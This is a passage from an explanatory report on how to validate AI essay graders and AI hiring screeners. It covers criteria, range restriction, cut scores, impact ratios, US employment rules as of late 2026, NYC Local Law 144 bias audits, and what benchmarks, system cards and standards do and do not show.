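The college first needs a criterion, which is the later outcome it will compare the scores with. Course grades are easy to collect, but they reflect more than writing. Marks on the course papers are a more direct test of the claim that students with a 4 can usually write adequate papers. The college could take two papers from each student, remove the names and placement scores, and have teachers from other classes mark them.

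The precaution about placement scores matters because a criterion can be contaminated, meaning that something irrelevant affects it. The retail chain with the AI interview scorer might check its "customer focus" scores against supervisors' ratings a year later. Supervisors who saw the interview scores may rate high scorers more generously. Even supervisors who never saw them may give confident speakers higher ratings, and the AI may also score those speakers higher. The scores and ratings would then correlate even if neither had much to do with customers. The chain could add customer complaints and staff turnover as criteria. Both depend partly on the store, but a confident manner is less likely to improve them.

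Résumé screeners have a worse problem. Developers often use recruiters' past behaviour as the criterion, so a screener that predicts it well may only be imitating the recruiters. Zhao and Wei point out that these records mix qualification with exposure and preference. A recruiter can't click on a résumé that the platform never displayed, and an applicant may ignore an invitation because the pay is low. Zhao and Wei also caution that better predictions on a company's stored records don't prove better hiring or job performance.

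### Range restriction and the 2022 correction

The college will see course papers only from students it placed in the course, all of whom scored 4 or above. Their scores vary less than those of the whole intake, and this makes the correlation with later marks smaller. Testers call this range restriction, and the usual correction is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the selected students and u is the standard deviation of scores in the whole intake divided by the standard deviation among the selected students. If the correlation is .30 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.6, u is 1.67 and R is about .46.

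The formula assumes that one straight line links scores to marks over the whole range, but the college has no papers from students below the cut to check this assumption. The college could get some by letting a random sample of students who scored a 3 start in the credit-bearing course.

The correction exaggerates validity if little restriction took place. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that this inflated decades of figures for hiring methods. Many of the studies tested employees who had been hired by other means, so their scores probably varied almost as widely as those of applicants. Earlier reviews had still applied large corrections to these studies. The table shows the paper's revised average correlations with job performance beside those from a widely cited 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter.

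| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |

The two columns draw on partly different studies, so the correction doesn't fully explain every change. Some researchers have replied that the new figures are corrected too little. But structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers use a rating scale, ranked highest, so they are the natural comparison for an AI interview scorer.

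The dispute matters to buyers because corrections can substantially raise the correlation a vendor reports. Suppose a vendor observes a correlation of .24 between its scores and supervisors' ratings. Correcting for the ratings' unreliability, with an assumed reliability of .60, raises it to .24/√.60, or .31. A second correction, which assumes that scores are 1.5 times as spread out among applicants as among employees, raises it to .44. Both corrections can be legitimate, but a buyer should ask for the uncorrected figure and the evidence behind each assumption.

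### What AI scores are known to predict

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best-known study comparing automated interview scores with work outcomes. Several of the researchers worked for HireVue, which sells automated video interviews. Across samples from five organisations, the scores had an average correlation of .24 with the outcomes before any correction. That is a useful level of prediction, but it looks lower than the figure for structured interviews, even after allowing for unreliable ratings. The models were built for this purpose, so the result doesn't carry over to a language model given only a rubric and a transcript.

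A vendor might also cite *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Applicants interviewed by an AI agent got 12% more job offers than those interviewed by human recruiters, and more of them were still in the job after a month. But human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the decisions in both groups, so the experiment is good evidence for letting AI conduct interviews and didn't test AI scores.

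Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019) reports a field experiment in résumé screening at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. Candidates selected by a machine-learning model were 14% more likely than the human screeners' choices to pass the interviews and get an offer. Those the company hired were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Every buyer should want this kind of evidence, but it comes from one company and a model trained on that company's records.

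There still seems to be little public evidence on whether a prompted language model's résumé scores predict job performance. Castleman and colleagues built résumé pairs that show whether a model notices missing qualifications. Alsayed's study used AI-generated interview answers, which Alsayed acknowledges can't establish validity in real recruitment. An employer that buys such a system today will probably have to collect the evidence itself.

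### Gain over the existing method

An AI score can predict performance and still be useless if the employer already knows what it adds. With two predictors, the share of variance in performance that they explain together is

R² = (r<sub>1</sub>² + r<sub>2</sub>² − 2r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>r<sub>12</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>12</sub>²)

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are their correlations with performance and r<sub>12</sub> is their correlation with each other. Suppose the retail chain's structured interviews correlate with performance at .42 and the AI's scores at .30. If the two sets of scores correlate at .60, R² is .18 and the combined correlation is still about .42, so the AI adds almost nothing. If they correlate at only .20, the combined correlation rises to .47.

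If the chain instead replaced the interviews with the AI, the correlation would fall from .42 to .30. That could still be sensible if interviewing everyone is too expensive and the chain currently guesses from résumés whom to interview. The right comparison is with whatever the AI would replace. For the college, this includes high school grades, which are free and reflect years of work.

### One prediction line for everyone?

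Suppose the college uses one line to predict every student's average mark on course papers, out of 100, as 40 plus 7 times the placement score. A student with a 4 should average 68. Differential prediction means that this line is wrong for a particular group. If second-language students with a 4 average 72, the score underpredicts their work, and the college is holding back some who would do as well as the native speakers it admits. In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed defining test bias as consistent errors of this kind.

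To look for such errors, the college can fit

expected mark = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>X + β<sub>2</sub>G + β<sub>3</sub>XG

where X is the placement score and G is 1 for second-language students and 0 for native speakers. If β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> are both zero, one line serves both groups. If only β<sub>2</sub> differs from zero, the lines are parallel and the error is the same at every score. If β<sub>3</sub> differs from zero, a point on the placement scale is worth more marks in one group than in the other.

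The random error that distorts DIF analysis also distorts this analysis. Suppose native speakers' true scores average 4, second-language students' average 3, and reliability is .75 within each group. Second-language students who get a 4 then have an average true score of 3.75. If each point of true score is worth 7 marks, they will average 1.75 marks less than native speakers with a 4, even if the grader is fair. Now suppose the grader takes half a point off every essay by a second-language student. Those who still get a 4 have an average true score of 4.125, so they will average about 0.9 marks more than native speakers with a 4. A bias worth 3.5 marks would therefore appear as a difference of less than 1 mark, so the college shouldn't take a small difference as proof that the scoring is fair.

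The criterion can also hide bias. If the course's teachers mark down the same foreign phrasing that the grader does, the placement scores will predict the teachers' marks well for everyone.

When the college finds a difference between groups, it is usually better to find the cause and change the grader, the task or the criterion than to set a separate cut score for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers to use different cut scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

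### Setting the cut score

Someone has to judge what is good enough before any calculation can produce a cut score. The college could ask teachers to read a range of essays without seeing the scores and sort them into "ready" and "not ready", then put the cut where it best separates the two groups. This method depends on how well the teachers can judge readiness from a timed essay. Alternatively, the college could use results from the course itself. If 40% of students with a 3 pass on their first attempt, 65% with a 4 and 80% with a 5, the college still has to decide which pass rate is high enough.

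Those figures don't settle where the cut belongs, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let W be the cost of holding back a student who would have passed, and F the cost of admitting one who then fails. If p is the chance of passing, admitting a student is the better bet when pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

p > F / (F + W)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the college should admit students to the credit-bearing course when their chance of passing is above 50%, which makes the cut score 4. If holding back a capable student is twice as bad, the threshold drops to 33% and students with a 3 should also start in that course. An applicant for a certificate should record how the two mistakes were weighed and who made that judgement. The rule leaves out the preparatory course's effect on students, which needs separate evidence.

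### How error changes placements near the cut

With a reliability of .75, the college's scores have a standard error of half a point. A student whose true score is 4.3 is 0.6 standard errors above a cut of 4. If errors follow a normal distribution, this student will score below the cut about 27% of the time.

| True score | Chance of scoring below 4 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 98% |
| 3.7 | 73% |
| 4.0 | 50% |
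| 4.3 | 27% |
| 5.0 | 2% |

These chances apply to unrounded scores. If the college rounds 3.5 up to a 4, the real cut is 3.5, and the student with a true score of 4.3 falls below it only about 5% of the time. But a student with a true score of 3.8 then has the 27% chance of falling below the cut, so rounding only shifts the risk to students with lower true scores.

A reliability of .75 leaves more students on the wrong side of the cut than people tend to expect. If the cut is at the average score and both true scores and errors are normally distributed, one student in six ends up on the wrong side. If everyone took the test again, 23% would get a different placement. With a reliability of .50, which the college might get from one essay and one run, a quarter of students would be on the wrong side.

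One remedy is to stop making automatic decisions near the cut. Alsayed's numerical scoring system did this by advancing applicants who averaged at least 3 out of 4, rejecting those at 1.5 or below, and deferring the rest. The college could automatically place students who score below 3.5 or above 4.5 and review everyone in between. The student with a true score of 4.3 would then have a 5% chance of being automatically misplaced and a 60% chance of being reviewed. If scores average 3.5, about a third of students would need a review. The review should include another piece of writing, because rereading the same essay can't correct for an unlucky topic.

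A firm that opens only the top 60 of 900 résumés also has a cut score, but that score depends on who else applies. An applicant who ranks 55th one month might rank 80th the next with the same résumé and score. The firm also assumes that small differences between strong applicants are meaningful, which is a stronger claim than that they all meet a minimum. US hiring rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000) warn that evidence sufficient to justify a pass-or-fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking.

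### Working out the impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, part of the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below .80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule applies to employment, not course placement, but the college's figures show what the ratio can fail to detect.

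In the DIF example, 60% of the native speakers and 50.7% of the second-language students passed. The ratio of these pass rates is .507/.60, or .84, above four-fifths. Yet the same figures showed moderate DIF against second-language students.

Now suppose the grader passes the same 30%, 60% and 90% of both groups in the low, middle and high strata, so there is no DIF. The native speakers are still spread evenly over the strata, but 200 of the second-language students are in the low stratum, 70 in the middle and 30 in the high one. Then 60 + 42 + 27 = 129 of the 300 second-language students pass, or 43%. The ratio is .43/.60, or .72, which fails the rule.

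A college therefore needs both the ratio and a DIF analysis. The ratio can look acceptable even when the grader is biased, and a DIF analysis doesn't measure how many students are placed in the preparatory course. In the second case, 57% of the second-language students would be placed there, so the college should make sure that the course helps them.

The rule also has exceptions in both directions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The college's gap of 9.3 percentage points is statistically significant (z is about 2.3), so an employer with the same figures couldn't rely on its ratio of .84 to rule out adverse impact. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose the résumé firm's 900 applicants are half men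 and half women, and the top 60 includes 34 men and 26 women. The ratio is .76, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Moving the cut score can change the impact ratio even if the grader stays the same. If two groups average 4.0 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, a cut score of 4 passes 50% of the first group and 31% of the second, a ratio of .62. A cut score of 3 passes 84% and 69%, which raises the ratio to .82. A buyer can therefore learn very little about its own impact ratio from one that a vendor reports at another customer's cut score.

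Under the Guidelines, agencies usually examine the parts of a selection process only if the overall result shows adverse impact. A later interview round could therefore hide an AI screener that removes far more women than men. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result doesn't protect an employer from claims about one step. Anyone certifying the screener should calculate the ratio for that step alone.

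### The Uniform Guidelines in December 2026

In early December 2026, the Uniform Guidelines are still formally in effect at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, but the federal government is dismantling them. Under the Guidelines, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or qualifies for an exception. Employers can validate a procedure with a criterion study, evidence about its content or evidence about the construct it measures. The Guidelines treat these as separate types of validity, which testing theory has since unified. They also allow new validation strategies once the psychological profession accepts them, and the argument-based approach seems to qualify.

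The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded on June 9 that these rules violate the Constitution and Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study, and called the burden excessive. In its view, aptitude tests, SAT scores and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Its examples don't include AI-scored interviews or résumés.

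The opinion interprets Title VII as keeping a limited form of liability for disparate impact (unintentional discrimination through a neutral-looking practice), under which the person suing must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) overstated the opinion's reach by describing it as declaring disparate impact liability unconstitutional.

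Agencies have acted on the new policy at different speeds. OPM, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations at the end of July but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew the department's copy, which covered federal contractors, effective October 26, but did not change other agencies' copies. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding the interpretive parts, effective January 2027. The record-keeping requirements are in a separate proposal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The final rule does not seem to have been published yet.

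Title VII hasn't changed. Ogletree Deakins notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that employers must still show that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Without the Guidelines, employers would lose the standard method for showing this. Courts may still treat the old validation principles as persuasive, so the firm advises employers to keep their validation records.

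Schools and colleges come under other laws, including Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations (Federal Register, 2025), but the change did not apply to every agency's regulations.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and thinks the legal test for any screening device should remain "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A validity argument is meant to answer the same question, whether or not the law requires an answer. If courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation, an AI judge could be lawful with far less evidence than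 a certificate should require.

### Accommodations and speech recognition

An accommodation, such as dictation for a student who can't type, removes an obstacle unrelated to the construct. Extra time is also fine, unless the college means to measure how fast students write. A tool that rewrites sentences would do part of what the test measures, so the score would no longer mean the same thing.

The college also has to check the grader on essays written with accommodations such as dictation. Dictated text tends to have odd punctuation and looser sentences, and few students will dictate, so comparing average scores won't show much. The college could take some dictated essays, have someone correct only the transcription errors, and have the grader score both versions. If the corrected versions get higher scores, the grader is penalising the dictation software's mistakes.

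Employers can use the same method on interviews. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five leading systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems are much better, but an employer still needs to know how its own system handles its applicants' accents, stutters and other speech disabilities. It could have people correct the transcripts of 50 interviews from each group and rescore them. If an applicant who stutters gets a 2 for "customer focus" from the automatic transcript and a 4 from the corrected one, the two-point loss is construct-irrelevant variance.

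Offering another route, such as typed answers or a human interviewer, helps only if applicants who take it have the same chance as other applicants. An employer should compare how long each group waits and how often its members advance. An alternative that takes three weeks longer isn't an accommodation if the job has been filled by then.

### Notice, human review and appeals

Students can ask for an accommodation only if they know how they will be assessed. Before the test, the college should tell them that an AI system will score the essay, what the system is supposed to reward, what the score will be used to decide and how to ask for another arrangement. Afterwards, each student should get their score, their placement and a deadline for appeals that falls before classes begin.

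A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they can reach a different conclusion from the AI. Reviewers should score the essay before seeing the AI's score, and they need enough time to read it and the authority to change a placement. If reviewers change only 2 placements in 200, the grader may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving its placements without checking them. The college could find out which by slipping in a few essays with scores it knows are wrong.

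Appeals mostly correct errors in one direction, because a student wrongly placed in the preparatory course may appeal, but few students wrongly excused from it will complain. Even wrongly placed students may not appeal if they don't know the system or assume that the computer must be right. If the moderate DIF in the earlier example puts 28 second-language students in the wrong course and 6 appeal successfully, 22 remain there. The college should therefore review a random sample of undisputed placements. It should also treat a high success rate among appeals as evidence about the grader's accuracy.

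Retake rules also change a student's chances. A student with a true score of 3.7 has a 27% chance of reaching 4 on one attempt. If the college allows a second attempt and counts the higher score, the chance rises to 47%. Averaging the two scores would reduce error without giving an advantage to students who can afford to retake the test.

### Does the placement help the students?

Accurate prediction doesn't show that a placement does any good. The table gives the percentage of students who eventually pass the credit-bearing course, depending on where they start.

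| Placement score | Start in the credit-bearing course | Start in the preparatory course |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 55% | 48% |
| 4 | 75% | 66% |
| 5 | 88% | 75% |

The scores predict success very well in both columns. But only students with a 2 gain from the preparatory course, and those with a 3 do worse if they start there. The cut should therefore be 3, because a cut of 4 would harm the students with a 3 by placing them in the preparatory course. No study of how well the scores predict marks would reveal that harm.

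The college can't fill in such a table from ordinary records, because it never sees how students with a 3 would have done in the other course. Comparing them with students who got a 4 doesn't solve this, since those students already write better. If the college had finer scores, it could compare students just above and just below the cut, who should be almost equally able. With a six-point scale, it would do better to assign borderline students to the two courses at random for a year. Measurement error near the cut already makes their placement partly a matter of luck, so this is less unfair than it may sound, and it would show the college how borderline students do in each course.

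*Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (Barnett, Kopko and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with nearly 13,000 students at seven community colleges in New York State. The colleges randomly assigned students to placement by the usual test or by an algorithm that also used high school grades. Compared with similar students who kept the test's placement, those the algorithm moved up to the college-level course were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to complete it within three terms, and those it moved down were 8 to 10 points less likely. For students near the boundary, starting in the preparatory course seems to have been the mistake, whichever method put them there, and a more accurate essay grader wouldn't have fixed that.

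An employer can run a similar check by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants its screener rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. If those applicants do as well as the ones the screener chose, the screener is saving recruiters time but not finding better candidates, and choosing applicants at random would cost less. The sample would also help the employer estimate range restriction, because it otherwise has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

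## Which links current AI evaluations leave untested

Following students into their courses takes at least a year, so the invented college will first want to know how much of the work other people have already done. If it asks the grader's vendor for evidence, it may get a benchmark result, a study of how often language models agree with people, the model developer's own test report and a certificate for the developer's management. An employer buying a résumé screener might also get a name-swap audit and a bias audit. Each of these can be good evidence for something, but the college still has to work out which inference it supports. (All figures for the college and the other hypothetical organisations in this section are invented.)

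### Agreement with human judges

In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a public competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), to predict the scores that people had given to school essays. The organisers released nearly 13,000 scored essays on eight tasks and ranked the entrants by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Researchers still use the essays as a benchmark.

A high QWK on ASAP supports part of the scoring inference, because it shows that a system can reproduce trained raters' scores on those eight tasks. The data don't link one pupil's essays on different tasks, so researchers can't measure how much a score depends on the task. They also contain no later grades. A successor, ASAP 2.0, adds information about the pupils' backgrounds, which makes group comparisons possible. A language model may also have seen public test data in training, a weakness that Castleman and colleagues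 mention in their study of résumé screening. The original ASAP essays have been online for 14 years.

The best-known study of language models as judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 and human experts compared pairs of answers to 80 sets of questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But chatbots had written all the answers, so the study supports a scoring inference about which chatbot answer people prefer. The college needs a scoring inference about how well a student writes. No More Marking's figure of 82–83% agreement on children's writing is much closer to that, although the judges there compared pieces of writing instead of applying a rubric.

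### Name-swap audits

A name-swap audit gives a screener copies of the same résumé under names associated with different groups, and compares how often the screener picks each one. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an American experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers, and those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

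Wilson and Caliskan applied the method to three language models in 2024, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. Castleman and colleagues tested newer models, signalling race and gender through names or details such as an award from a professional association for one group. By contrast, some of these models favoured Black and women candidates for some occupations, including software engineering. A buyer therefore can't assume that a result for one model and occupation holds for another. Averaging across occupations can also hide bias. A screener that picks women in 60% of evenly matched pairs for nursing jobs and 40% for engineering jobs would average 50%, the same as an unbiased screener.

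An audit that compares the scores of two copies of a résumé with different group labels is a good test of one assumption of the scoring inference, that group labels don't affect the score. But a screener that picked résumés at random would pass. So would one that penalised career breaks, if both copies had the same work history.

To catch screeners that seem fair only because they choose at random, Castleman and colleagues also test pairs in which one candidate is better qualified. They then check whether the screener passes over the better candidate more often when that person belongs to one group rather than the other. They say most earlier studies tested fairness across groups without testing whether the model could identify the better candidate.

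### What New York's Local Law 144 makes auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

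The calculations are simple. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) reproduces the city's rules, which treat two kinds of tool differently:

- If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward or receive a given classification.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample.

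The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The summary must give the number of people whose group is unknown. The auditor can leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify doing so.

The auditor should normally use records of the tool's real use, which may come from several employers, but can use test data if there aren't enough records. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, sets no requirements for test data and no standard of statistical significance. It also forbids auditors to guess people's race or sex. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to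 the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. According to DCWP, it also doesn't require an employer to do anything in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The notice to applicants must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses, but nobody has to show that the tool assesses them. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but the rules don't require the employer to offer an alternative.

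In one of the city's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". To complete the audit, the auditor only has to calculate what share of each group scored above the median. The employer doesn't have to define culture fit or show that people who have more of it do the job better.

### Why an impact ratio doesn't show validity

The impact ratio used in bias audits contains no measure of qualifications or job performance, so it can't separate good selection from bad. Suppose the firm with 900 applicants replaces its résumé screener with a lottery. Men and women now have the same chance of being picked, so apart from luck the impact ratio is 1, the best possible result, even though the lottery ignores the résumés. A screener that accurately detects a required licence could score below .80 if fewer people in one group hold the licence. The ratio does provide evidence for the decision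 inference, because it shows who gets through.

Even that evidence can be misleading, because the scoring rate doesn't depend on the employer's real cutoff. Suppose the firm's screener scores 450 men and 450 women, and 225 of each are above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But recruiters open only the top 60 résumés, and 45 of those are from men. The selection rates are then 10% for men and 3.3% for women, a ratio of .33.

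Pooling data from several employers can also hide a problem at one of them. At one employer, 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is .50. At a second, 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women advance. Together, 50% of the men and 45% of the women advance, and the ratio is .90. The first employer may rely on an audit of the pooled data as long as it contributed its own data, even if the two employers are hiring for different kinds of jobs.

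Missing information can change the result just as much. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is .90. Another 100 applicants didn't give their sex, and 40 of them advance. If half of those 100 were women and all 40 who advanced were men, the true rates would be 56% for men and 36% for women, and the ratio would be .64.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found this problem in real audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, they collected all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports. Most audits didn't report results suggesting a violation of the four-fifths rule, but many of the tools could have violated it once the researchers allowed for people with missing demographic data. They also criticised the audits for unclear pooling of data, poor use of test data and measures that don't match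 how employers use the tools. An earlier search by Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 audits. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of these ratios were above .80 and 20% had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

Some auditors have similar complaints. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits at their firm, Eticas.ai. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists limitations of the law in areas including data requirements, the groups covered, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data.

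### Enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it more than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the AI's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could conclude that the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

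For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors told Gerchick and colleagues that the data they needed was hard to get. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that employers could pick favourable results.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem when it looked at the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

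Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including closer review of bias audits. It refused to study why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. DCWP also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the department relies on complaints and most callers can't get through.

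Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, says DCWP has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and that the agency lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but they would still measure the same ratio.

Local Law 25 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026) may be a more relevant development. It requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. Depending on how the city carries it out, the study could provide evidence about consequences, which Local Law 144 hardly addresses.

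### System cards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST draft

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on an AI model, usually published when the model comes out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes results on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), in which a model reads a short passage about people from different social groups and answers a question about them. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the test checks whether the model then relies on a stereotype.

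A bad result on BBQ would give the college good reason to test its grader more carefully, but a good one wouldn't show that the grader treats second-language essays fairly, because answering questions about people is a different task from marking their writing. The developer also can't test a rubric and instructions it has never seen. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many organisations use general models for hiring without adapting them. They say it isn't clear whether AI companies give any guarantee of validity that outsiders can check.

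ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal review. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside auditor had certified it under the standard. A vendor that builds a grader on Anthropic's Claude models could truthfully mention this, and it gives some reason to expect that Anthropic keeps records and handles changes in an orderly way. But the auditor examined how Anthropic manages AI and did not test how well any grader marks essays, so an organisation could meet the standard and still sell a grader that rewards length.

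NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is a method for planning evaluations. An organisation using it puts an AI system through a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of events the organisation designs to produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6.

The college could use this framework to cover all four inferences, with one event each for edited essays, second essays and later course papers, and a fourth that compares how borderline students do in each course. It could also design a TEVV-Athlon that tests only agreement with teachers. A reviewer therefore couldn't tell from the statement "we followed the NIST framework" which inferences have support. NIST has good reasons for this flexibility. When it outlined a possible international standard on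 AI testing in 2025, it planned to leave out specific methods because they were changing so quickly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a separate draft, it acknowledged that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid "are only beginning to emerge".

### The evaluations on the chain

| Evaluation | Scoring | Generalization | Extrapolation | Decision |
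|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay benchmark (ASAP) | Partly: agreement with trained raters | Untested: no pupil's essays compared across tasks | Untested | Untested |
| Agreement of a language-model judge with people (Zheng and colleagues) | Partly, but for chatbots' answers | Untested for people | Untested | Untested |
| Name-swap audit (Castleman and colleagues) | Partly: effect of group labels | Slightly: similar results with three wordings of the instructions | Untested | Untested |
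| Local Law 144 bias audit | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly: who advances, with no check on ability |
| System card (GPT-5) | Indirectly: general tendencies to stereotype | Untested for the buyer's task | Untested | Untested |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Untested | Untested, though orderly change control helps | Untested | Untested |
| NIST draft AI 200-2 | Depends on the tests chosen | Depends on the tests chosen | Depends on the tests chosen | Depends on the tests chosen |

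A vendor could supply all of the first six items in the table without any evidence that its scores predict how people perform outside the test. Some systems have such evidence; the HireVue study, for example, compared interview scores with work outcomes. But getting this evidence takes a separate study, and nothing in the table requires one.

The results in these rows also can't simply be added together, because they may come from different systems. If the benchmark used one model, the name-swap audit another and the system card a third, the vendor has only one partial result for each.

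### What reviews of published studies have counted

In *A systematic review of automated writing evaluation systems* (2023), Huawei and Aryadoust classified 105 papers on automated scoring of writing by the inference each one tested, using a longer chain than Kane's four inferences. Scoring was the most studied inference, and domain description, which the TOEFL chain calls domain definition, was the least studied. Most studies reported results supporting the inference they tested. The review came out just as researchers began to use prompted language models for scoring, so these patterns may not hold for research on those models.

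Reviews of AI hiring have found even less evidence of validation. In 2020 Raghavan and colleagues examined the public claims of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments and found that few disclosed much about how they had validated their products. In 2026 Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on AI recruitment. None directly evaluated privacy, none evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, and none established that an AI could safely make the final employment decision.

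Zhao and Wei chose the 40 works to show the range of systems and evidence, and they warn against treating their counts as rates for the whole field. Their main argument is close to Kane's. They rank kinds of evaluation by the strongest claim each can support. The weakest claim is that a system extracts facts from a résumé correctly, and the strongest is that it improves outcomes. They argue that a stronger claim needs new evidence, not just a more persuasive interpretation of existing evidence.

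Nobody seems to have published the most useful count, which is how many studies of prompted language models report reliability across tasks, matched group comparisons, later performance and effects on people. Such a count may soon be possible, because NCME's *Hands-on Demo with triageQ & the GenAI Evidence Hub Research Repository* announced in October 2026 that volunteers had released a coded collection of papers on the validity, reliability and fairness of generative AI in three areas of assessment. For now, the available counts support only the narrower conclusion that researchers have tested scoring more than anything else and that published evidence about hiring is thin throughout.

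### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

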